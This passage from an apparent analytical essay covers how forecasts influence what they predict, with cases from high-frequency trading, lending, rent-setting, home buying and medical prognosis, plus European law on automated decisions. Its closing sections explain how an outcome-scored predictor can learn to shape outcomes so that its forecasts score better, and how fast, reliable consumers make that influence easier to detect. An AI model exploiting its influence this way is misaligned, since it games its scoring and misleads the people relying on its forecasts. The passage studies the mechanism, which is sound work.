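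Other traders reduce their orders before a release. Scholtus and colleagues found that the number of shares on offer near the best price began to fall about three minutes before a 10 a.m. release, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by roughly 30 per cent. On days with no release, the supply of shares also dipped for about 175 milliseconds at exactly 10 a.m., probably because some programs trade at set times.

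More recent work describes similar conditions. *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances* (2025) finds that around economic releases, liquidity tightens, orders arrive more slowly and each one moves the price further. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) studies company earnings announcements, many of which come after the main market has closed. Trades began 15 milliseconds after the announcement, and there were more than 800 in the first second.

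### Why numbers draw a steadier response than text

Programs that trade on a scheduled statistic are given its source, release time and meaning in advance, whereas programs that read articles can misclassify a story's subject, age or tone. Most programs trading on the statistic subtract a similar consensus forecast from it, so they may buy different amounts but will rarely differ on whether the figure beat the forecast. That regularity would make it easier for a learning predictor to detect its own influence.

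Higher-than-expected inflation or claims for unemployment benefit were bad news for shares, so a programmer has to reverse the sign of those surprises. The 2016 draft also found some evidence that the same surprise had different effects at different stages of the business cycle. A few of the 18 releases, including consumer prices, produced no significant reaction in the first ten seconds, either because nobody supplied them in machine-readable form or because the fast traders thought them unimportant.

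### The Federal Reserve's decision of September 2013

Central banks announce their decisions in words, which somebody has to turn into a trading signal. Many traders had expected the US Federal Reserve to reduce, or "taper", its bond purchases, but at 2 p.m. on 18 September 2013 it said that it would not yet do so. In *Einstein And The Great Fed Robbery* (2013), the market data company Nanex called the next ten milliseconds the most active in the history of American share and futures trading. Nanex also argued that somebody had received the news early.

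Its argument was based on the speed of light. News from Washington normally reaches the exchanges near New York in about 2 milliseconds and those in Chicago in about 7, so New York reacts first. This time, gold futures in Chicago and a gold fund in New York both jumped in the same millisecond, immediately after 2 p.m.

Nanex considered two explanations. A news service might have reduced the decision to a message such as "No Tapering" and placed it in advance on computers beside the exchanges in both cities, set to release it at 2 p.m. Or a trading firm might have known the decision beforehand and programmed its machines to wait until 2 p.m. Nanex thought the second more likely, because timed releases were usually up to 15 milliseconds early or late, and this reaction began within one millisecond.

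Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm with an interest in the matter, replied within days in *Study Of Federal Reserve Announcement, September 18th, 2013* (2013). The firm objected that Nanex had used timestamps from a combined price feed, which are unreliable at this scale. Virtu's own clocks recorded the first trade in the S&P 500 fund 0.4 milliseconds after 2 p.m. and the first trade in the matching Chicago futures 2.1 milliseconds after the hour. Virtu said the difference was almost exactly what the extra distance to Chicago would require, and concluded that there was no evidence of a leak.

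Virtu's figures do not fit that conclusion very well. The difference is 1.7 milliseconds, but light needs at least 2.1 milliseconds to cover the extra 391 miles. Light also takes 1.1 milliseconds to travel from Washington to New York, so no signal sent at 2 p.m. could have caused a trade there 0.4 milliseconds later. Virtu conceded that the signal seemed to have left Washington before 2 p.m.

*The Fed Robbery Revisited* (Zaatour and Tyč, 2013) used the exchanges' own timestamps and found that they fitted a simultaneous release in both trading centres at exactly 2 p.m. It also reports a trading industry group's statement that the Federal Reserve had moved from a lock-up to an embargo that March, which made a simultaneous release unsurprising. Simultaneous release is Nanex's first explanation, and the more likely one. It does not require anything to have travelled faster than light, because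 the news would already have been in both cities. The timestamps cannot rule out a leak, though, since a firm that knew the decision and waited until 2 p.m. to trade would have produced the same ones.

The Federal Reserve was worried enough about early trading after its meeting to question news organisations, according to AP's *Fed concerned about early trading after meeting* (2013). A month later, it announced a press lock-up from which reporters would send the news over Fed-controlled data lines, according to *Fed announces enhanced news security procedures* (Crutsinger, 2013).

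Journalists could receive embargoed material remotely through a Federal Reserve application, according to *The Board Should Strengthen Controls to Safeguard Embargoed Sensitive Economic Information* (2016), an audit by its inspector general. The material included policy statements and officials' projections for the economy and interest rates.

Trading firms do not publish how their programs read these documents today. A program can treat a rate projection like an employment figure. If officials' median projection is 3.6 per cent and traders expected 3.4, the surprise is 0.2 percentage points. A statement is harder to interpret, because the program has to compare its wording with the previous one or pass it to a language model, which may misread it.

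A rate projection, unlike an employment figure, is a forecast, and the officials who make it also set the rate. If a high projection pushes up market interest rates at once, borrowing becomes more expensive before the officials raise their own rate. They may then need to raise it by less than they projected, which would make the projection partly self-defeating.

### Two seconds for sale

Reuters sold some traders early access to the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence. It charged them up to $6,000 a month to receive the result at 9:54:58 a.m., two seconds before its wider release. Press reports suggested that other traders did not know about the arrangement. In July 2013, Reuters agreed to end it.

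Chordia and colleagues used the arrangement to test whether subscribers were profiting from their head start at other traders' expense. If they were, their profits on the survey should have fallen after July 2013 by more than profits on other releases. The 2016 draft finds no significant difference. Average profits on the survey were at most $6,000 per release in the fund and $8,000 in the futures. Prices made 73 per cent of their ten-second move within half a second of the early release, so subscribers were mostly competing with one another.

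Some releases were worth far more than the average. On 15 March 2013 a poor result lowered the fund's price, and the draft estimates the profit at about $32,000 in the fund and $353,000 in the futures. The averages are also a poor measure of fairness, because anyone who traded in those two seconds without the figure was dealing with people who had it, even if competition left each subscriber with a small gain.

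### The British forecast of November 2025

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the official forecasts for Britain's economy and public finances. On 26 November 2025 its forecast was due out when the budget speech ended, which was at 1:38 p.m., but anyone who guessed the document's web address could open it two hours earlier.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined the website's records and reported in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) that there were 534 failed attempts to open the file before staff uploaded it. The attempts began the previous afternoon. 520 of them carried the same unusual browser description, and for hours at a time these came every 60 to 90 seconds. The NCSC thought it highly likely that a program had made them. The first full copy went to one of that program's addresses at 11:35:17 a.m.

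Reuters sent its first alert, about £26.1 billion of tax rises, at 11:41. The BBC (2025) reports that journalists had guessed the address from the pattern of earlier ones, and that the OBR's own inquiry called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. That inquiry found 43 successful requests. The NCSC had fuller records and found at least 24,701 downloads, only 13 of them before the Reuters alert. It agreed that a badly configured website was the cause and found no sign of a hostile attack or inside help. It did not examine trading, so whether anyone profited in those six minutes remains unknown.

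Bond traders reacted to the headlines at once. Jackson (2025) reported in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades* that the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.500 to 4.419 per cent within minutes, rose to 4.562 per cent and later stood at 4.473 per cent. The pound dipped on the early release, then rallied, according to Continuum Economics' *GBP rallies on UK Budget, but due to forecasts more than measures*. Roshan (2025) reported in *UK budget* that it rose from about $1.3153 to $1.32.

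The surprise rule explains the first move in bonds but not the second. The OBR forecast that the government would beat its main budget target by £22 billion; markets had expected £15 billion. The £7 billion surprise was good news for bondholders, so yields fell. But the OBR also cut its growth forecast for 2026 from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent, and ING's *Gilt yields fall after Autumn Budget despite lack of 2026 tax hikes* (2025) points out that almost none of the extra tax would arrive in 2026. Traders needed time to weigh these points against the headline number. Nobody has published records that distinguish trades made by programs from trades made by people in either move.

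The reaction to the OBR's forecast could have changed the forecast's accuracy, because lower yields cut the government's interest bill and make a budget surplus more likely. ING put yields 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points below their level before the release. A fall of 0.04 points saves £120 million a year on £300 billion of new bonds, roughly what the government planned to sell that year. Even if the fall lasted through four years of similar sales, the saving would reach only about £0.5 billion a year, against the £22 billion margin, so the forecast was at most very slightly self-fulfilling.

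The NCSC recommended moving such documents to the government's main website, which has built-in controls for timed publication. By June 2026 the OBR was using both that site and its own, according to the OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026).

### Efficient prices or a costly race

The case for fast trading is that it puts public information into prices quickly and cheaply. In the 2016 draft, prices fully absorbed the surprises within about five seconds. Dealers who can change their prices quickly can also afford to offer better terms. Chordia and colleagues conclude from the falling profits that competition is working and that limits on fast trading could do harm.

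Low profits are weak evidence against waste, however. If firms keep spending on speed until it barely pays, their profits will be small because the money has gone into cables, computers and data feeds. One company built a $300 million fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York to save three milliseconds on a round trip. By comparison, if fast traders in the futures together earned $50,000 from each of 18 monthly releases, they would make about $11 million a year. The cable served many other kinds of trading, but firms compete on speed in all of them.

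The evidence on whether fast programs improve trading conditions is mixed. Scholtus and colleagues found that when programs competed more actively to offer the best price around releases, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower and volatility was lower. When programs were more active across the whole range of orders, the gap was wider and, in most tests, volatility was higher.

There is a reasonable case for having prices reflect a release within seconds rather than minutes, because people who trade in between get a more accurate price. The case for saving the last few milliseconds is much weaker. Hardly anyone except the firms competing on speed benefits if a share price reflects an employment report after 5 milliseconds instead of 500, and those firms still have to pay for the extra speed.

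## Model scores that decide without a person

When a trading program misreads an employment figure, its owner can see the mistake in the price within seconds. But a lender whose model wrongly rejects a good borrower may never find out, because the borrower never gets a loan to repay. Similar models help set rents and choose which patients get treatment.

A scoring pipeline starts with features, recorded facts about a person such as income or missed payments. A model turns the features into a score, usually the estimated probability of some event. Software compares the score with a threshold, then approves the application, refuses it or changes the price. The company later records what happened and retrains the model on those records, which the model's earlier scores helped to produce. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a group of people the software keeps refusing can therefore shrink or even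 vanish in later training data.

### How a refusal hides the evidence

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is 30 per cent or more. The model's estimates are accurate for group A, too low for group B and too high for group C.

| Group | Applicants | Model's estimate | Real chance of default | Decision | Defaults on record | Estimate after retraining |
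|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10% | 10% | Lend | 60 of 600 | 10% |
| B | 200 | 20% | 35% | Lend | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| C | 200 | 35% | 15% | Refuse | None | 35% |

The lender discovers its mistake about group B when it loses money on their loans, but it has no loans to group C that would reveal its mistake about them. Retraining therefore corrects the overly optimistic estimate for group B and leaves the overly pessimistic one for group C in place. The new model matches every default rate in the lender's records, yet it still rejects 200 people who are safer borrowers than group B.

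A real model estimates group C's risk partly from similar people in other groups who did get loans, which can raise or lower the estimate. Lenders can also look up how rejected applicants later handled loans from other companies. But those loans may have had different rates and sizes, and people whom every lender refused leave no such record.

Lending to a random 40 of the 200 people in group C would settle the question. The lender could expect about 14 defaults if its model were right and about 6 if the real risk were 15 per cent. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* generalises this idea. It proves that a learner with data from randomly assigned decisions can find a nearly optimal decision rule using ordinary machine-learning methods, even if the decisions affect people's outcomes in complicated ways. The proof assumes that every decision is equally likely for every person. For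 a lender choosing between approval and refusal, that would mean approving half of all applicants at random, so lenders would want a much smaller trial.

### A lender that follows its model

Upstart runs an American online lending marketplace, where its models assess applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the first half of 2026, 91 per cent of loans on the platform went through without human intervention by the company, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

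This percentage covers only loans that Upstart's partners made, so it is not the follow-through rate, r. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans and a conversion rate of 20.6 per cent, which is the share of genuine requests for a loan offer that ended in a loan. The automation figure therefore excludes about 1.65 million requests, some from people who failed the model's test and others from people who turned down an offer. The remaining 9 per cent of loans also do not show how often a person reconsidered a score, since staff may only have been checking documents.

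Upstart publishes an index of how much economic conditions add to the risk of its personal loans. A value of 1.0 is the baseline, and 1.5 means that conditions add about 50 per cent to the risk. The index rose by almost 0.2 points in the summer of 2025. Executives said in Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that the models responded by approving fewer people, charging higher rates and sometimes offering smaller loans. Conversion fell from 23.9 per cent in the second quarter to 20.6 per cent in the third. At the earlier rate, the third quarter's requests would have produced about 69,000 more loans.

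The index soon fell back. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said the model may have overreacted, but that he preferred this to a model that underreacts. He also told investors that "we don't overrule the model". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said that with hindsight one could call the episode "a bit of a false negative". He attributed part of the response to sampling error, because Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy. The company had since changed its method and expected to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion caused by sampling error.

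Early repayment by borrowers was one of the signals that made the model more cautious. A loan that is repaid early earns less interest to cover the losses on other loans, so the model charged more, even though early repayment usually suggests that borrowers' finances are improving.

It is hard to tell whether the gloomier forecast was self-fulfilling. Upstart is too small to cause a downturn by tightening its lending, but higher rates could have pushed some of its own borrowers into default. In mid-2026 Upstart expected its personal loans from that quarter to earn their target returns. If the model had badly overestimated the risk of the people it approved, those loans should have earned more than their target, unless the higher rates caused extra defaults. The returns provide no evidence about the risk of the people it turned away.

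Upstart's records do show errors of excessive optimism. The company expects loans made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to fall short of their targets. A lender discovers such errors by making the loans, as with group B in the example. Outsiders will know less about excessive caution, because Upstart plans to stop publishing its conversion rate in 2027. It says the figure no longer reflects how the business is doing.

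### Rents that software recommends

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes the three models in its newest product. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew a lease, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one afterwards. The software uses these forecasts, among other things, to estimate supply and demand at a building and recommend a rent.

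Landlords can reject a recommended rent, but they can also turn on auto-accept, which puts recommended rents into effect automatically. For a landlord who accepts every recommendation this way, r is 1.

These models forecast what tenants will do, and the rent depends on the forecast. The forecast could be self-defeating. If the software forecasts that most tenants will renew, it also forecasts few empty apartments and presumably recommends a higher rent, which gives tenants a reason to leave. That reason is weaker if competing landlords use the same software and also raise their rents, because tenants who leave have fewer cheap apartments to move to.

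The government's complaint concerned this second effect. The government accused RealPage of using landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors, and of designing the software to raise rents more readily than lower them. Competitors' rents determined a price floor and ceiling for each building, and the software could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. The rents that one landlord charged could therefore raise the floor for its competitors.

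RealPage denies this account. It said its use of confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025). The argument has some basis, because the confidential data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, so no trial tested how much the software had affected rents.

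A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement is only between the US government and RealPage, WSOC-TV reported, although a number of states had joined the lawsuit as plaintiffs. The main terms are:

| Part of the pipeline | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | No confidential data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
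| Data used to train the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Price limits | The landlord sets them, and they must allow rents to fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling |
| Auto-accept | Still allowed, but each landlord must choose the settings |
| Overrides | RealPage may not obstruct them or reward landlords for accepting its recommendations |

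Suppose the floor is $1,500 a month and the ceiling is $2,000. If the landlord lets the software go 5 per cent above the ceiling, to $2,100, the software must also be able to go 5 per cent below the floor, to $1,425.

The settlement still allows a landlord to let the software set every rent automatically, so r may hardly change. It restricts the shared data that could make competing landlords' rents move together. It also slows the models' learning, because RealPage has to wait at least a year before training them on how tenants responded to recent rents. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that by up to 18 months.

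### An estimate that became an offer

In 2021 the American property website Zillow began using its own estimate of a home's value as its opening cash offer for some homes. That November it announced that it would stop buying homes, after paying more for many of them than it expected to get back.

An estimate used as an offer can fulfil itself in a single sale, because if the owner accepts $300,000, that becomes the sale price and the estimate looks perfect. But owners know things about their homes that are missing from the model's data, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Suppose Zillow offers $300,000 for each of two houses, one worth $280,000 and the other $320,000. The owner of the cheaper house sells and the other owner refuses. Zillow's records then show one sale at exactly the estimated price, although it overpaid by $20,000.

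Like the lender in the earlier example, a company that buys homes based on its own price estimates cannot see its pessimistic errors, because owners refuse offers that are too low. It discovers that an estimate was too high only when it tries to resell the home. A company that buys many homes in one area might also push up local prices, which would make its estimates look better for longer. Zillow's losses suggest that its buying did not raise prices enough to make its estimates come true.

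### Treatment that follows a prognosis

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but a hospital usually learns whether each patient lived or died. However, it sees that outcome only under the treatment the patient received. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how an accurate model can do harm in this situation while its accuracy appears to improve.

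Their example is radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise a hospital to give it to fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

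The numbers below are invented to show the effect. In this example, radiotherapy does not improve the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours, each group has 100 patients and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| Tumour growth | Survival forecast | Survival when everyone got treatment | Treatment under the new rule | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% | Yes | 60% |
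| Fast | 40% | 40% | No | 20% |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the model had already predicted lower survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between them and the other patients.

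Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once doctors start using it. This differs from the definition used so far, but the forecast here meets both because acting on it makes death more likely. They also prove that whether a rising AUC is a good or bad sign depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats under the new rule.

| New rule | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
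|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers the most familiar use of such models. If a hospital gives an effective preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one. Their heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it because it had helped prevent heart attacks.

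Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a survival forecast of 40 per cent, 40 per cent survive. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, each group's survival rate must have stayed the same. Either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. In this setting, a model that stays calibrated has been useless for choosing treatments.

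In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because only 20 per cent of the patients with a 40 per cent forecast now survive. This failure is a useful warning, but the obvious response, retraining the model on the new records, removes the warning while the harm continues. The forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 20 per cent. That forecast is self-consistent, because it leads the hospital to withhold treatment and 20 per cent of the patients then survive.

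The argument assumes a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The paper uses no patient data, so it cannot show how often such harm occurs. But in simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at ordinary treatment effects, even where the treatment helped patients on average and worked about equally well in both groups. Doctors already use some prognostic scores in the way the paper warns about. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

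Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some doctors at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also criticise American and European regulators for guidance that focuses on monitoring a model's predictive performance, because their results show that such monitoring is not enough to protect patients.

### When European law treats the score as the decision

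Often, one company produces the score and another acts on it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no such decisions, because it only supplied scores and the lenders decided.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The court reasoned that people could otherwise lose the law's protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it had made no decision.

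The court did not set a numerical threshold, but its test is close to a test of whether r is high. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. An agency whose customers often depart from its scores could better argue that the score was only one piece of evidence.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough (C-203/22). If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation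 against the company's interest in secrecy.

The court suggested that a company could explain a result by saying how different personal data would have changed it. This could help applicants correct mistakes or change their behaviour to get a better score. Some changes, such as paying off a debt, also lower the risk of default, while others improve only the score, as when companies avoid the negative words that trading programs count.

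In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The change would let a company rely on an automated decision to enter into a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

### What a human reviewer changes

A reviewer affects the pipeline only by sometimes departing from the score, in either direction. The threshold model assumed that nothing happens when a forecast is below the threshold, but a doctor may treat a patient whom the model did not flag. Let r₀ be the share of cases below the threshold in which the action happens anyway. The influence of crossing the threshold is then

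(r − r₀) × (q1 − q0).

The percentages below are invented to show how much this can matter.

| Who decides | Action above the threshold (r) | Action below the threshold (r₀) | Difference made by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| A reviewer who nearly always agrees | 98% | 1% | 97 points |
| A reviewer who mostly uses other evidence | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

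The score makes little difference to what the reviewer in the last row does. The reviewer follows the model in 70 per cent of flagged cases, but takes the same action in half of the other cases. A company could estimate the score's effect by comparing cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, since they should be almost alike apart from the flag.

The published figures for Upstart and RealPage are not enough to make this comparison. Upstart counts loans that needed no human involvement, and RealPage's landlords have a right to override recommendations, but neither shows how often a person changed the outcome. An average could also hide large differences in r between decisions. A landlord might automatically accept any rent change of up to 3 per cent and review larger ones, so that r is 1 for small changes and much lower for the rest.

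Reviewers can also recover some of the evidence lost when applicants are refused. If a loan officer approves some applicants whom the model would have turned down, the lender sees whether they repay. But the officer will pick the ones who look most reliable, so their repayment record will make the whole rejected group seem safer than it is. Approving applicants from that group at random would avoid this bias.

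Human involvement can shrink quickly. Upstart automatically approved less than 1 per cent of its home loans in June 2025, when it introduced instant property valuations, and about 20 per cent that October. It had also begun using AI to do the work of the people who review applicants' documents.

When a program replaces the human reviewer, a second check may add no judgement. In the Aave failure of March 2026, for example, the safety rule limited how far the automated agent could move the reference rate but did not test whether the resulting cap made sense.

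## Why fast and predictable responses make influence easy to learn

When a reviewer relies mostly on other evidence, a predictor's score has less influence, and that influence is harder to detect in the records. Replacing the reviewer with software increases the influence and lets a learning predictor discover it from fewer forecasts. Easy discovery matters most when the predictor is outcome-scored, meaning that somebody trains or pays it according to how well its forecasts match what happens.

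### Influence without intention

A predictor can learn to use its influence without intending to, because training makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well, whether they did so by anticipating the event or by changing it.

However, much depends on how the forecasts are produced. Suppose a lender charges more interest when its forecast of default, p, is higher, so that a borrower's actual chance of default is 0.10 + 0.5p. If the lender retrains its model on its latest records, each new forecast equals the default rate that the previous one led to. Starting from 0.60, the forecast moves to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and eventually settles at 0.20, where it is accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general theorem that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved.

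But the forecast with the lowest error is zero, not the stable forecast of 0.20. Once borrowers have reacted, the average squared error of a forecast p is 0.10 + 0.30p, which gives 0.16 at 0.20, 0.145 at 0.15 and 0.10 at zero. Low forecasts score better because they keep interest rates down, which makes repayment easier to predict. If the model publishes slightly different forecasts for similar borrowers, and training favours whichever scored best, the forecasts will drift down to zero. The model will then predict that nobody will default, although one borrower in ten does.

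Old records don't show the advantage of lower forecasts, just as they didn't for the bank that kept publishing 0.60. When scored against the outcomes of borrowers who had received a forecast of 0.20, a forecast of 0.15 has a higher error than 0.20 does (0.1625 against 0.16). To discover the advantage, the learner needs exploration, which is variation in its published outputs that lets it see what each one leads to. A predictor may explore because somebody built randomness into it, or because its operator tries several versions and keeps the one with the best live results.

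### How reliability reduces the number of trials

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 without the action and 0.7 with it, so q1 − q0 = 0.4. A predictor publishes a triggering forecast for one group of cases and a lower forecast for a similar group. If the action never happens without the trigger, the event's probability differs between the groups by

d = r × (q1 − q0).

Chance also makes the groups differ. With n cases in each, the difference between their observed event rates has a standard error of √(2m(1 − m)/n), where m is the average of the two probabilities. Medical statisticians often ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. That requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

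n = 16 × m(1 − m) / d², or 4/d² when the event is close to even odds.

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, recommended memorising this rule for rough estimates.

| Follow-through rate (r) | Shift in probability (d) | Trials needed in each group (4/d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 625 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 25 |

Raising the follow-through rate from 5 to 100 per cent makes the influence 20 times as large and cuts the number of trials by a factor of 400, because d is squared. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* advises using the short formula only for groups of 10 to 100. However, the two formulas agree near even odds, and even in the 5 per cent row the longer one gives about 8,600.

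The same arithmetic applies to the human reviewers described earlier. A learner needs 27 trials per group when the reviewer nearly always agrees with the score, and 625 when the reviewer mostly uses other evidence.

Most training methods adjust the model after each batch of outcomes, without waiting for a statistically significant result, so the trial counts are best read as a guide to how often those adjustments go in the right direction. With 25 cases in each group, the observed difference has the right sign more than 99 per cent of the time if follow-through is certain, but only about 56 per cent of the time if its probability is 5 per cent. A weak signal can still add up over many forecasts. Upstart's partners made over 400,000 loans in one quarter. At that rate, 20,000 trials would take less than a week, although the outcomes would take months or years to arrive.

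Influence that is easy to detect may still not reduce the predictor's error. Suppose a forecast can trigger an action that changes an event's probability from 0.3 to 0.7. An accurate forecast has an average squared error of 0.21 at either probability, so the predictor gains nothing by triggering the action. If the action instead raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the error of an accurate forecast would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, and training would favour the forecast that triggers it.

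### How speed reduces the noise

Prices move for many reasons between a forecast and its scoring. If the changes in successive minutes are independent, their variances add up, so the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of time. For a trading day of 390 minutes,

noise over t minutes = daily volatility × √(t/390).

Suppose that daily volatility is 1 per cent and that a forecast makes programs trade at once, moving the price by 0.1 per cent. If that movement lasts until the forecast is scored, it takes (2 × noise / 0.1%)² trials for the average movement to be two standard errors from zero, where noise is the standard deviation of the price's other movements between publication and scoring.

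| Time from forecast to scoring | Noise | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.05% | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.28% | 31 |
| 1 day | 1% | 400 |
| 5 days | 2.2% | 2,000 |

The induced movement is about two standard deviations of the noise over one minute, but only a tenth of a standard deviation of the noise over a day. Lehr's stricter standard doubles every figure in the last column and leaves the ratios unchanged. Fast scoring also lets a learner fit in more trials. At one per trading day, 400 trials would take about 19 months.

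These formulas suggest that a learner could detect very small effects if the scoring came soon enough. A correct high score from RavenPack added about 0.0045 per cent to a share's price change in the first five seconds. On the assumptions above, detecting an effect of that size would take about 40 trials if scored after five seconds and nearly 200,000 if scored after a day. Both numbers are too low, because single shares usually vary by more than 1 per cent a day, and by even more just after news, but scoring after a day would still require far more trials.

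Economists face the same problem when they try to isolate the effect of a central bank's announcement on interest rates. *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013) compares an ordinary regression with a method that allows for background noise, measured in similar periods without an announcement. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates when the policy surprise was measured over 30 minutes. When it was measured over a day, their estimates had opposite signs in three of six cases, and the ordinary regression greatly overstated the precision of its estimates.

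A short window isolates an announcement's effect only if the announcement causes much more variation than everything else in the window. Casini and McCloskey (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies*, point out that a trading day consists entirely of short windows, so if prices ignored all other news in each of them, prices would never respond to other news at all. Judging by relative variation, they found both the 30-minute and the one-day windows in Nakamura and Steinsson's study roughly adequate, so they are less worried about the longer window. A fast response likewise helps a learner only if the response is large compared with whatever else is moving the price. The learner could infer very little from a forecast published in the same minute as a surprise tariff announcement.

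### Which output gets the credit

A learner that issues many forecasts also has to work out which of them led to a given result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Suppose a model publishes a forecast every minute. If a program trades on each one within a second, the latest forecast is the obvious candidate for any unusual price change that immediately follows. If a committee acts on one of the forecasts a day later, the model will have published more than a thousand others in the meantime, so it is harder to tell which one led to the result.

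*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two difficulties that people often confuse. The first is delay, which forces the learner to ignore many irrelevant outputs between the one that mattered and its result. Most methods deal with this by giving more credit to recent outputs, which is usually right when the consumer is fast, but when it is slow, reinforces forecasts that happened to come out shortly before the result. The second difficulty is weak influence, when outcomes vary at random and hardly depend on what the learner does. A reliable consumer reduces this problem, whatever its speed.

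Delay alone costs a learner less than one might expect. Theorists study it with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own choice. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that if each option's results come from a fixed distribution, delay only adds to the regret. The bound in Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, has roughly this form:

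regret = sum over worse options of (log T / gap) + average gap × most results outstanding at once.

Here T is the number of rounds and the gap is how much worse an option is than the best one. If results always arrive 100 rounds late, the second term stays at about 100 times the average gap, however large T is. The first term is 20 times as large for a gap of 0.02 as for a gap of 0.4, so over many rounds, small differences between options hurt a learner much more than late results do.

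A learner can also tolerate some uncertainty about which choices produced which results. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the results arriving in each round, without knowing which choices they came from. Delay still only adds a term to the regret, provided the learner knows the average delay or an upper limit on it.

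In these models, though, a delayed result is no noisier than an immediate one. A price change does get noisier with time, because other events also move the price. A fast consumer therefore helps the learner mainly by leaving less time for other events before the forecast is scored, and less by shortening the wait.

### When the forecast is a fixed function of its inputs

The trial counts above assume that a predictor publishes different forecasts for similar cases. Many models never do, because they calculate the forecast from the inputs by a fixed formula, so two applicants with identical records always get the same score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that in general nobody can then separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the inputs, however many records they have.

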